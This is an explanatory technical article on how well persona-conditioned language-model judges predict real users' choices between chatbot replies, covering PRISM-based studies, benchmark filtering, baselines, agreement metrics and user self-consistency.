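# Agreement between persona-conditioned model judges and the real users they imitate

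## What it means for a model judge to agree with a user

A persona-conditioned judge is a language model that receives a description of a person and predicts which of two chatbot replies that person would prefer. Researchers use such judges in place of real users, mostly to test chatbots that adapt to the individual. They check a judge's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the person's actual choices. Much of this work uses PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people in 75 countries who described themselves in a survey, wrote their own prompts and rated several models' replies.

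One of those people is a woman aged 25 to 34, a student with a bachelor's degree who has never married. She named responsibility as a main value, and she did not want an assistant that answers "I don't know" or tells her to look online. She asked what happened to the Romanov family. Reply (a) was a single sentence stating that the Romanovs ruled Russia for over 300 years until the revolution of 1917. She chose reply (b), which began with the same sentence and then described the abdication of Nicholas II, the execution of the family in July 1918 and the secret disposal of the bodies.

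*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes a user's profile and her choice of response (b) over response (a), but no judge's prediction for this pair. Suppose a model reads the profile and also predicts (b), so that it agrees with her. A model that knew nothing about her would very likely have picked (b) too, because (a) hardly answers the question. The agreement may therefore not depend on the profile, even though she wanted proper answers and (b) is the fuller one.

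### Preferences, reward models and judges

A choice like hers is a pairwise preference, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. She may have liked the content of (b), its length or its tone, but the mark doesn't show which. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this difficulty preference attribution.

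Developers collect thousands of such choices and use them to train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x and σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then steer the chatbot toward replies with high scores. An ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score for every user. Pluralistic alignment aims to build models that serve people whose preferences and values differ, and personalization is the form of it that adapts to each user.

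A language model can also act as a judge without training on preferences for the task. It is given a prompt and two replies and asked which reply is better. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) adapts this method into a persona-conditioned judge for PRISM. The judge's prompt lists the user's age, sex, race, countries of birth and residence, employment, education, marital status and religion, gives the question and the two replies, and asks which reply this user would most likely prefer.

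The unconditioned judge is the same model answering the same question about the same pair, but with no information about the user. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls its unconditioned judge the Base Judge. It sees neither a persona nor any of the user's earlier judgments, so its answers show what the model would pick for any user.

### Why researchers simulate users

Real users cost money and are hard to recruit again. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned two years after the original study and were paid £12 an hour for about 52 minutes each. Pay alone came to roughly £5,500 for one comparison of four models. A team that wants to compare twenty training settings would have to go back to the same people with twenty sets of replies. Simulated users are available immediately, and Kirk and colleagues note that published research on learning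 from users' preferences typically relies on them for evaluation.

The other main use is to generate preference data for training when too few people have labeled the same material. He and colleagues list other uses for a faithful simulation of one evaluator, including auditing an evaluation and identifying whose perspectives it underrepresents.

Li and colleagues trained personalized versions of Llama 3 8B on PRISM choices and used simulated evaluation to test them, with GPT-4o playing the participants. For each comparison, GPT-4o received the participant's demographics, self-description, stated preferences, feedback after the conversation, and choices in other turns. It chose between a reply from the personalized model and a rival reply. One rival was a model that saw the users' written profiles but learned nothing separate for each user. Across 76 turns from 20 users, GPT-4o favored the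 personalized models over that rival in 62% to 66% of cases. It also favored them over the replies the participants themselves had chosen in 61% to 62% of cases. Ties counted as wins for both sides.

No participant had read the new replies, so no recorded choice could confirm or refute GPT-4o's verdicts. Kirk and colleagues partially checked them in 2025 by showing returning participants replies from a model trained by the same method. Participants chose the best opening reply from four models. They picked the personalized model's reply in 31.8% of trials and the reply from a model trained on everyone's pooled choices in 28.5%, a split of about 53 to 47 between those two. The studies can't be compared directly because they used different base models and the models had different information about each user. Still, real people showed a much weaker preference for the personalized model than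 GPT-4o had when imitating them.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed simulated users for training. Their method treats each user's taste as a weighted sum of a few scoring functions that all users share:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i¹φ¹(x, y) + … + λ_iᴶφᴶ(x, y)

Here the φ are the shared functions and the λ are user i's weights. Once the functions have been learned, ten or twenty answers from a new person are enough to estimate that person's weights. But learning the functions requires many users' verdicts on the same pairs of replies, which PRISM lacks because its participants wrote their own prompts. So Shenfeld and colleagues had a model role-play PRISM users until every prompt had 50 preferences. They give the lack of overlapping human labels as their reason, and they call for a dataset that has them.

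In another test, 28 volunteers preferred the personalized reply to GPT-4o's default in 67% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence for the method, but little evidence that the role-played PRISM labels match real users' preferences, because the scoring functions in that test came from a different synthetic dataset.

For the role-play, they followed the protocol of *PERSONA* (2024), a testbed for pluralistic alignment by Castricato and colleagues, and cited its high correlation with human preferences. But *PERSONA* describes a correlation between a model's ability to imitate a persona and a human annotator's, so the two can agree with each other and both be wrong about the person they are imitating.

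### The expectation from 2023

Much of researchers' confidence in role-played verdicts came from model judges that did not have to predict a particular user. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared such judges with human raters on general chatbot replies, and Dong and colleagues give the resulting agreement as over 80%. Dong's group used that figure as the benchmark for their own persona-conditioned judges, which fell short of it.

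This figure is outdated. It describes the models of 2023 on a task in which the judge had to pick the reply that raters in general liked. The benchmark behind it included some role-play, but with personas as thin as "imagine you are a doctor". Dong and colleagues point out that knowing a person is a doctor gives little insight into what that person likes to drink. They call this problem persona sparsity, meaning that a description may be accurate but irrelevant to the choice being judged. Even high agreement with general raters is no evidence that a judge can handle persona sparsity.

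### Three questions in one accuracy figure

If someone reports 75% accuracy for a persona-conditioned judge, a reader might want to learn from that number whether the judge picks the reply that most people prefer, whether it picks the reply preferred by the user it imitates, and, when it does pick that user's choice, whether the profile is the cause.

An invented case shows how far apart the answers can lie. The user's profile asks for a chatbot with opinions of its own.

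| Item | The two replies | Most people choose | This user chose | Judge without profile | Judge with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. History question | A answers it; B breaks off | A | A | A | A |
| 2. Recipe request | A starts with its view of the dish; B gives the recipe | B | B | B | B |
| 3. Travel question | A suggests a route; B refuses | A | A | A | A |
| 4. Religion in schools | A takes a side; B sets out both | B | A | B | B |
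| Matches with this user | | 75% | | 75% | 75% |

The judge with the profile is right three times out of four. The same judge without it is also right 75% of the time, as is a rule that always names the majority's choice, so the profile does not improve accuracy. Item 4 is the only one where knowing the user could have corrected a wrong prediction, and there the judge predicted the majority's choice.

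Another judge uses the profile and predicts A on item 4, which is correct, but also on item 2, which is wrong. It too scores 75% and shows no gain, although the profile changed two of its four predictions. A zero gain can therefore mean either that the judge ignored the profile or that using it corrected as many predictions as it made wrong, and only comparing the predictions item by item can distinguish the two.

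An ordinary reward model predicts the majority's preference by construction. Li and colleagues prove that when several users have judged the same pair of replies, the best-fitting pooled model gives each reply a probability equal to the share of users who chose it. If 70% of users always want the longer summary and 30% always want the shorter, the model gives the longer one a probability of 0.7 for everyone, which is off by 0.3 for the majority and by 0.7 for the minority. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with ten annotators whose labels they rewrote so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. A model trained on the pooled labels ranked the summaries correctly 75% of the time for the seven and 25% of the time for the three, which is worse than chance.

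*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that when groups of annotators disagree systematically, a judge may match the overall result but diverge from every group. For example, if half the raters give a joke 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, a judge that answers 3 matches the mean but agrees with none of them.

The gap between the crowd and the individual also turns up with real PRISM participants. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the same conversations their participants had ranked, the estimated overall strengths of the four models correlated at 0.99 with the human estimates. For the single participant, GPT-4o named the favorite model in 40% of trials, against 25% by chance. Somebody who wants to know which chatbot people like better on the whole could be fairly content with that simulator. For predicting one person it is weak. (In the original PRISM data, the majority's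 choice on a given pair is itself unknown, for the reason that troubled Shenfeld and colleagues: the participants did not share prompts. Any claim about what most people would have chosen there rests on a model or on new labels.)

Testing whether the profile causes the agreement requires comparing the judge's accuracy with and without it. On PRISM, Dong and colleagues measured 72.8% accuracy with the profile and 68.5% without, so most of the judge's advantage over chance did not depend on information about the user. They attribute this to the reply pairs in PRISM, which often differ so much in quality that the preferred reply is evident whatever the persona. Ryan and colleagues' filtering of the same dataset is consistent with this explanation. When building a benchmark, they discarded pairs on which five model judges all agreed, considering them either too obvious or the product of a mistaken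 or adversarial choice. This reduced their PRISM material from 26,663 pairs to 16,705.

The subtraction isolates the effect of the profile only if the two prompts are otherwise identical, and sometimes they are not. In their prompt without a persona, Ryan and colleagues told the model to speculate about the person's tastes before answering. In their prompt with a persona, they told it that it is a personalized reward model for this user and should think carefully about what the user will like. A difference in accuracy between the two prompts therefore combines the effect of the persona with the effect of the changed instructions.

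## Choosing the users' labels and building test pairs

Accuracy also depends on who decided which reply was better. A first-person label is a choice or rating by the user whose preference the judge must predict. A third-person label is someone else's guess about what a described user would prefer. Third-person labels are easy to get because anyone can read a description and guess, and the person described need not exist. But a judge that agrees with these guesses, such as those by *PERSONA*'s annotators, may not agree with the user.

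### Labels from people other than the user

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", the habit of trying a chatbot on one's own tasks and judging the answers by one's own criteria. They had persona-conditioned judges compare answers to coding problems on behalf of invented users, such as a beginning student and an advanced developer. Six graduate students then did the same for 32 pairs of answers. On the 24 pairs from standard benchmark problems, students and models agreed about 90% of the time. On the other eight, from problems rewritten to suit the persona, they agreed 50% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 40% of the time. Because ties were allowed, 50% is not exactly the rate expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was −0.06.

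The students found the task exhausting. Some skimmed the longest answers, and some could not tell whether an answer met technical preferences they did not share. Itzhak and colleagues call the result on rewritten problems inconclusive, which is fair for eight items. A larger sample would make the result more stable, but it still would not measure agreement with users, because the research team wrote the personas, such as the beginning student, and no real users behind them could say which answers they preferred.

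*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Its questions come from an existing dataset, and each has a rubric listing the points that the person asking wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that followed the rubric, which counted as the preferred reply, and one that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators then scored both replies in all 2,830 pairs from 1 to 5 on how well they met the rubric. Replies that followed it averaged 4.8 to 4.9, depending on the topic, and the others averaged 1.4 to 1.5. A model judge that was also given the rubric ranked the two replies in the same order as the annotators in 2,758 pairs (97.5%).

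The annotators and the model used the same list of criteria, and one reply in each pair was designed to violate them. The 97.5% figure is good evidence that a model can check a reply against written criteria. However, the person who asked the question never chose between the two replies, and the judge did not have to infer the criteria from a profile.

The paired replies also differ in more than personal fit, since annotators scored the rejected replies 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness than the preferred ones. Judges given neither a rubric nor a profile mostly scored well above chance, and the best reached 76% on one topic. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and what makes an answer good for anyone.

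### PRISM's first-person labels

In PRISM the users supplied the labels themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited the 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers. Participants first filled in a survey, where they gave their demographics, their experience with language models and a short description of their values, and used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. They also wrote a "constitution", Kirk's team's term for a few sentences on how an AI model should behave whatever the task.

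Each participant then had conversations with the models, ideally six, with two on any subject, two about the participant's values and two on something controversial in the participant's community. Participants saw up to four models' replies to their opening prompt and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two replies, both from that model. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated replies.

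Participants completed the survey before they saw any reply, so a profile drawn from it cannot reveal a later choice. After each conversation, they explained why they had preferred the winning model and commented on the exchange. A profile that includes those comments reveals the answer for that conversation. The later turns also reveal it, because they continue from the model that the participant rated highest. A judge of an opening-turn pair should therefore see the opening prompt and the two replies, but nothing that came later.

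The 21 models date from 2023, and Kirk's team instructed them to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, both to limit the burden on participants and to stop length from swaying the ratings. As a result, PRISM can't show whether a judge can predict which users like long, structured answers. Some differences between the replies had little to do with personal taste. For instance, refusals got markedly lower scores.

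Kirk's team recruited 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States to match census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, and these two groups make up 40% of PRISM's participants. The other 900 or so came through 33 national studies, an average of about 27 people per study. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans White, Western and educated, and that it contains only English speakers who do paid online tasks. An accuracy figure for PRISM as a whole is little guide to a judge's accuracy for users in any one country outside the two large samples.

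### From ratings to pairs

A judge that picks between two replies needs pairs, and PRISM has ratings. The usual conversion compares every reply in a turn with every other. Suppose a participant gives four opening replies, A to D, the scores 90, 72, 70 and 31. That makes six pairs:

| Pair | Preferred reply | Gap in points | Kept if the minimum gap is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (90) and B (72) | A | 18 | Yes |
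| A (90) and C (70) | A | 20 | Yes |
| A (90) and D (31) | A | 59 | Yes |
| B (72) and C (70) | B | 2 | No |
| B (72) and D (31) | B | 41 | Yes |
| C (70) and D (31) | C | 39 | Yes |

These six pairs depend on one another. Six independent choices could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but four replies can be ranked in only 24. If A beat B and B beat D, then A must also have beaten D. If D was a refusal, a judge that merely recognizes refusals gets three of the five remaining pairs right. If the participant's hand slipped on D, that single error puts three labels in doubt.

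Treating pairs from the same turn as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. If each turn yields m pairs and the judge's successes within a turn have correlation ρ, the variance of the accuracy estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five pairs per turn and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. Pairs from different turns of one person are also related. The simplest remedy is to compute the confidence interval by resampling whole users, and another is to draw a single pair from each turn.

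Comparing all replies also gives opening turns a lot of weight. PRISM has 8,011 opening turns with up to six pairs each and 19,161 later turns with one pair each, so opening turns are under a third of all turns but can supply over 70% of the pairs. Later pairs are probably harder to judge, because both replies come from a model that the user already liked. Kirk and colleagues found that those replies were more alike in style and content and closer in score. It makes sense to report the two kinds of turn separately.

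The example uses the same minimum gap as Ryan and colleagues' benchmark. A minimum gap makes sense because somebody who scores one reply 72 and another 70 may have no real preference, and a slider is not that precise. But dropping such pairs raises accuracy without improving the judge. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right on each of the five clear pairs and a 50% chance on the near-tie, its expected accuracy is 75% on all six pairs and 80% without the near-tie.

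How much accuracy rises depends on the cutoff, and there is no standard one. Kirk's team used a tie threshold of 5 points when they ranked the 21 models. A fixed cutoff also treats users unequally, because someone who scores everything between 60 and 80 loses many pairs with real preferences that would have been kept if they had used the whole slider. Reporting accuracy separately for small, medium and large score gaps avoids most of these problems.

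### The three filters of PersonalRewardBench

Most PRISM pairs were not made to test personalization, so Ryan and colleagues tried to select pairs that could test it. Their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench (unrelated to Personalized RewardBench), combines PRISM with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models.

The first filter keeps users with at least five pairs, since anyone with fewer has too little data for both examples and test items. The second keeps prompts and replies that leave room for personal taste. GPT-4o-mini applied this filter, using written guidelines to judge whether two reasonable people could disagree about which reply is better. A request to sort seven numbers fails this test. The filter was right on 83% of the examples that Ryan's team had labeled by hand, all from Chatbot Arena, so it must have wrongly kept a fair number of pairs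 and wrongly removed a fair number of others.

The third is the filter that drops pairs on which five model judges all agree. None of the five was given a profile, and each judged every pair in both orders.

| After this step | PRISM pairs | PRISM users | Chatbot Arena pairs | Chatbot Arena users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least five pairs per user | 52,580 | 1,294 | 10,092 | 1,004 |
| Open to personal taste | 26,663 | 734 | 3,927 | 353 |
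| Five judges disagree | 16,705 | 720 | 1,338 | 131 |

Ryan's team give 68,371 as the number of PRISM pairs before filtering, but that is PRISM's count of rated replies. Even if every opening turn had four replies, the dataset could yield only 67,227 pairs, so it is unclear how many the first filter removed. They also count the final PRISM users as 723 in one place and 720 in another, a minor discrepancy. The second filter removed over 40% of the benchmark's PRISM users, so the remaining users are no longer the sample that Kirk's team recruited.

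Each user's conversations were sorted by time. The first half served as examples of the user's taste, the next 20% were used for validation, and the last 30% supplied the test pairs. This prevents a judge from seeing one pair from a turn as an example and another from the same turn in the test.

### Why the last filter pushes accuracy toward 50%

The five models in the last filter were unconditioned judges. If each gives one verdict per pair, at least one model disagrees with the others on every pair that survives, so at most four of the five can match the user. Their average accuracy on the filtered set therefore cannot exceed 80%, however well they did before. On a pair that split them three to two, it is either 60% or 40%. The filter will affect other models with similar preferences in the same way. One of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, was also among the judges that Ryan's team later tested,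 so its own verdicts had helped determine which pairs it was tested on.

The size of the effect can be worked out. Let u be the share of pairs on which the five agree. A judge's accuracy before filtering is then

accuracy on all pairs = u × (accuracy on agreed pairs) + (1 − u) × (accuracy on disputed pairs)

The last filter removed 9,958 of 26,663 PRISM pairs, so u is about 0.37. If an unconditioned judge were right on 68% of all pairs and 90% of the agreed ones (both figures are assumed), its accuracy on the disputed pairs would be about 55%. Filtering alone would therefore lower its score by 13 points, with the same model, prompt and user labels.

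Scores on filtered and unfiltered PRISM therefore can't be compared. Dong and colleagues' unconditioned judge reached 68.5% on PRISM pairs without this filter, while Ryan and colleagues' unconditioned judges scored between 52% and 57% on filtered pairs. This gap isn't evidence that either team made a mistake or had a weaker model. Gains from personalization can't be compared between the two sets either. If a profile makes no difference on the agreed pairs, removing those pairs turns a gain of 3 points on the full set into nearly 5 points.

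The filter is a sensible way to remove pairs that any judge would get right. It removed a prompt asking for films like the video game *Factorio*. The request is a matter of taste, but presumably one reply was so much better that taste didn't affect the choice. However, five models can also agree with one another and disagree with the user. In the example above, this would happen on a tenth of the agreed pairs, or about 1,000. Some such choices are surely mistakes, but others may reflect unusual preferences, and a profile could help most in those cases. I would want accuracy on the removed pairs reported next to accuracy on the rest.

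### Replies that differ, and items that several people judged

Filters can only select from the replies in a dataset, and PRISM's may be too alike for some purposes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If both replies in a pair are secular, the user's choice doesn't show which kind they prefer, and a judge given the information that the user is religious can't use it to predict the choice.

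To see how common the problem is, Zhang's team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies that differed on two dimensions from international research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from security to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the English replies of the 21 language models the team tested fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. When a model produced four separate replies to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking for four replies at once that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

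Zhang and colleagues also found that standard training methods struggled to learn these value preferences from PRISM's original replies, and did much better with replies written to differ. So when a description of someone's values adds nothing to a judge's accuracy on PRISM, the cause may lie in the replies as well as the judge. But a profile is more useful to a judge when the replies are written to differ than when they are ordinary chatbot replies, so a gain measured on such replies may shrink in everyday use.

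Zhang's team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The labels are first-person, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation of the choice. At least ten people judged each of about 2,580 sets of a prompt and its replies. These sets partly provide the overlapping human labels that Shenfeld and colleagues found missing from PRISM. The nearest equivalent in PRISM is a group of people who happened to ask the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, but they did not all rate the same replies.

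With shared items, a researcher can count what most people chose instead of estimating it with a model. Ten people are still a small sample for this, and the count has to leave out the user whose choice the judge is predicting, which leaves nine. If 60% of the population prefers one of two replies, a majority of nine randomly chosen people will favor the other one about 27% of the time.

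## Baselines, upper limits and scores

An accuracy of 65% may be good or poor. It depends on what simpler methods score on the same pairs and on how often users would repeat their own choices. A sound test of a persona-conditioned judge draws on these comparisons:

| Comparison | How it predicts | What the judge shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Picks either reply with equal probability | It has some information about preferences |
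| Longer reply | Always picks the reply with more words | It responds to more than length |
| Unconditioned judge | Same model and instructions, no profile | Adding a profile helps |
| Swapped profile | Same judge, another user's profile | The right profile helps more than a wrong one |
| Majority baseline | Picks what most other people chose on the item | It knows something about this user that the crowd's choice doesn't reveal |
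| Per-person majority baseline | Picks the label this user gives most often | It responds to the replies, not just to the user's labeling habits |
| Pooled reward model | Scores replies after training on many users' choices | It predicts better than a trained model that ignores who is asking |

### Simple rules and swapped profiles

Random choice gives 50% agreement on pairs, 33% if users may also answer "neutral", and 25% if the task is to name a favorite among four replies.

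The longer-reply rule is easy to run and is needed as a baseline for PRISM, despite the instruction to keep replies short. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed 29,347 opening replies from the dataset. Of the twelve text features it measured, length had the strongest association with ratings: replies one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. In the follow-up study by Kirk and colleagues, every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose an opening reply by 1.57. A judge that simply prefers longer replies will therefore appear to capture its users' individual preferences.

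Comparison with the unconditioned judge isolates the effect of adding information, but that information can help for reasons unrelated to the particular user. In a study by He and colleagues, trained annotators could answer A, B or neutral. When asked which reply was more harmless, they answered "neutral" 44% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no information about them, did so less than 2% of the time, which alone kept its accuracy below about 58%. The researchers then added demonstrations, or examples of an annotator's earlier choices, to the judge's prompt. Demonstrations show the model that neutral is a normal answer, even if they come from a different annotator.

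A swapped-profile control separates the effect of having the right person's profile from the effect of having any profile. He's group compared predictions based on the right annotator's demonstrations with those based on other annotators' demonstrations for the same items. Accuracy was 47.7% with the right annotator and 45.0% with others on harmlessness, and 51.5% and 47.1% on helpfulness. About three to four points came from using the right person's examples. However, a wrong profile can also mislead a judge, which makes the right one look more useful than it is, so a report should give scores with the right profile, a wrong one and none.

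Swapping can also serve as a statistical test. Chen and colleagues tested whether PRISM participants who called a quality such as creativity important gave more weight to text features meant to capture it. They randomly reassigned the participants' stated priorities 1,000 times. About 17% of the random assignments produced a link at least as strong as the real one, so the real link could easily be due to chance.

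The per-person majority baseline, which always predicts each annotator's most frequent label, matters when labels have a fixed meaning. On harmlessness it was right 50.2% of the time, slightly more than the 49.0% that He and colleagues' personalized judge averaged on the same items. On helpfulness the judge did better, 52.7% to 46.4%, but neither difference was statistically significant across annotators. When two replies appear in random order with no neutral option, always predicting the first reply is no better than chance. A more useful baseline in that case predicts that the user will keep preferring longer or shorter replies, as they did in earlier choices. For either baseline, the tester must learn the user's habit from choices outside the test set.

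A tester should also run every pair in both orders and try more than one wording of the profile. In *The Missing Coefficients*, a 2026 work on adapting models to personas, between 16.5% and 36.3% of the judges' verdicts depended on which reply came first. In one comparison, paraphrasing one persona's description raised that share from 49% to 73%. Dropping the pairs on which the verdict changes with the order would remove hard cases and raise the score, so it is safer to keep them and count each as half right.

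### What can replace a majority vote in PRISM

Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, normally only one person rated each pair, and there is no majority vote to count.

The best available substitute is a pooled reward model trained on other users' choices. Ryan and colleagues trained three such models, which reached 61.7% to 64.3% on their filtered PRISM pairs. Unconditioned judges built on the same language models reached 51.7% to 54.4%. An unconditioned judge is therefore a poor proxy for the crowd's preferences, and beating it doesn't show that a judge has learned anything about the individual user. The comparison slightly favors the reward models, because their training data included earlier choices by the test users, though without identifying them.

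Chen and colleagues built a much simpler pooled model from text features, the identity of the model that wrote each reply and the reply's position on the screen. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly for participants whose data it had not seen. Their pairs had not gone through Ryan's filters, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. A more flexible pooled model added 1.11 points, while the most helpful kind of personal information added 0.13 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). These are statistical models, not language-model judges, but a judge that beats a weak pooled model by a point may likewise do so because the baseline is weak.

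A simpler baseline is to pick the reply from whichever model other users rated higher. In Chen's analysis, model identity and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. The baseline can't choose between replies after the opening turn, because both come from the same model. In 17,908 pairs from these later turns, predictions using feature weights learned from opening turns matched the user's preference only 54.8% of the time.

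Collecting new votes on PRISM pairs would give a real majority, but the voters would be judging answers to somebody else's question. Datasets with shared items avoid this problem, provided the majority excludes the user being predicted. The "oracle consensus" of He and colleagues predicts each person's label from the majority of the item's three annotators, including that person, and scores 79.8% on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness. If an item counts only when at least two of the three agree, this method cannot score below 67%. A majority that excluded the user would probably score lower.

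### Accuracy, gain, kappa and tau

Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the judge picks the reply that the user preferred. It can give each pair equal weight or each user equal weight. If a judge is right on 32 of one user's 40 pairs and 5 of another's 10, its accuracy is 74% over all pairs but 65% as an average over the two users. Chen and colleagues average over users, so that users with more pairs do not count for more.

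Agreement scores need a stated rule for counting ties. The figure of over 80% agreement between model judges and human raters, which shaped expectations in 2023, excluded ties and inconsistent annotations. *Style Over Substance* (2023) points out that agreement in the same study was about 60% when those cases were included.

Personalization gain is the accuracy of the persona-conditioned judge minus that of the unconditioned judge on the same pairs. It also equals

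gain = (pairs the profile corrects − pairs the profile spoils) / all pairs

If adding a profile corrects 110 of 1,000 predictions but makes 90 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. A profile that corrects 20 and makes none wrong gives the same gain, so the numbers of corrections and new errors are worth reporting alongside it.

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

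Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and user labelled items independently, each with their usual mix of labels. Suppose that on 100 items the user has no preference 90 times and the judge also predicts no preference 90 times. They agree on 82 items with no preference and 2 with a preference. Accuracy is 84%, but p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.11. The judge predicts each label in the right proportion but can hardly tell which items the user has a preference on. If both always give the same label, p_e is 1 and kappa is undefined. This happened in *PairPref* (2026), where two annotators marked all 400 preferences in a benchmark as still valid. When the choice is between two replies in random order, p_e is about 0.5 and kappa is roughly twice the accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information beyond accuracy.

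Kendall's tau compares two rankings. Of the N pairs that can be formed from the ranked items, let C be the number that both rankings order alike and D the number they order differently. Then τ = (C − D) / N, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. Without ties, C + D = N. Adding the two equations gives 2C = N(1 + τ), so

share of pairs ordered alike = C / N = (1 + τ) / 2

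If a user ranks four replies A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs. Kendall's tau is then (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and the share of pairs ordered alike is 83%. That share equals (1 + tau)/2. The formula also works for an average tau over many rankings, so an average of 0.2 means that the judge orders 60% of pairs as the user does. It counts each tie as half right.

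In the same example the judge names the wrong favorite, so its top-choice accuracy is zero. A researcher should pick the measure that matches the judge's intended use, such as pair accuracy for training a chatbot on pairs. Error in predicted ratings can give yet another result. Chen and colleagues found that weights fitted to each participant slightly improved predictions of how high the ratings were, but did not detectably improve the predicted order of the replies.

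### When a personalized judge beats the majority

Where a majority vote exists, simple algebra shows how good a judge has to be. Let d be the share of deviation items, on which the user chose differently from most people. The majority baseline is wrong on all of these and right on the rest, so its accuracy is 1 − d. Let a be the judge's accuracy on the items where the user sides with the majority, and b its accuracy on deviation items. The judge wins if

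(1 − d) × a + d × b > 1 − d

which rearranges to

d × b > (1 − d) × (1 − a)

The left side is what the judge gains by predicting unusual choices correctly, and the right side is what it loses by getting ordinary ones wrong. With d = 0.22 and b = 0.36, close to the values He and colleagues measured, the left side is about 0.079. Dividing by 0.78 gives 0.10, so a must exceed about 0.90. Their overall accuracy figures imply that a was about 0.52 on harmlessness and 0.58 on helpfulness.

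The requirement eases as users become more unusual or the judge gets better at spotting it:

| Share of deviation items (d) | Accuracy needed on other items if b = 0.36 | Accuracy needed on other items if b = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

If there are only two possible answers, any departure from the majority on a deviation item is correct. The judge then has to depart from the majority more than (1 − d)/d times as often on deviation items as on other items. At d = 0.22, that is about 3.5 times as often.

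A judge can fail this hard test and still be useful, because most new prompts have no majority vote to use instead. For those prompts, the alternative is a pooled reward model, which predicts the majority imperfectly.

### How consistent users are with themselves

Users don't always repeat their own choices, so even an ideal judge would miss some of them. A user may find the two replies nearly equal, skim one of them, slip on the slider or want something different a month later. Researchers measure self-consistency by showing people the same pair again after a delay, with the earlier answer hidden and preferably with the replies in reverse order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a test of this kind in which annotators rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale. Their second ratings differed from the first by 0.33 points or less on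 average. People are probably more consistent when judging similarity than when stating a preference.

There is little test-retest evidence on preferences themselves. The most relevant comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair used stored information about the user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later.

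| First judgment | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The ten participants chose the same reply only about two times in three when a comparison was repeated, even though the questions were their own. With only 75 repeats, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79% even if the repeats were independent. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as inconsistent.

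Retest agreement is only a practical ceiling, because a judge can sometimes exceed it. Suppose a user has an 80% chance of choosing one of the two replies on every pair. Two independent answers then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a judge that always picks the likelier reply is right 80% of the time. If the user instead always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, retest agreement is again 68%, but no judge can do better than 68%. In general, if r is the retest agreement and the user's tendencies stay the same between sessions, the best possible accuracy lies between r and (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2. A score of 72% against a measured ceiling of 68% is therefore not necessarily the result of overfitting or a counting error.

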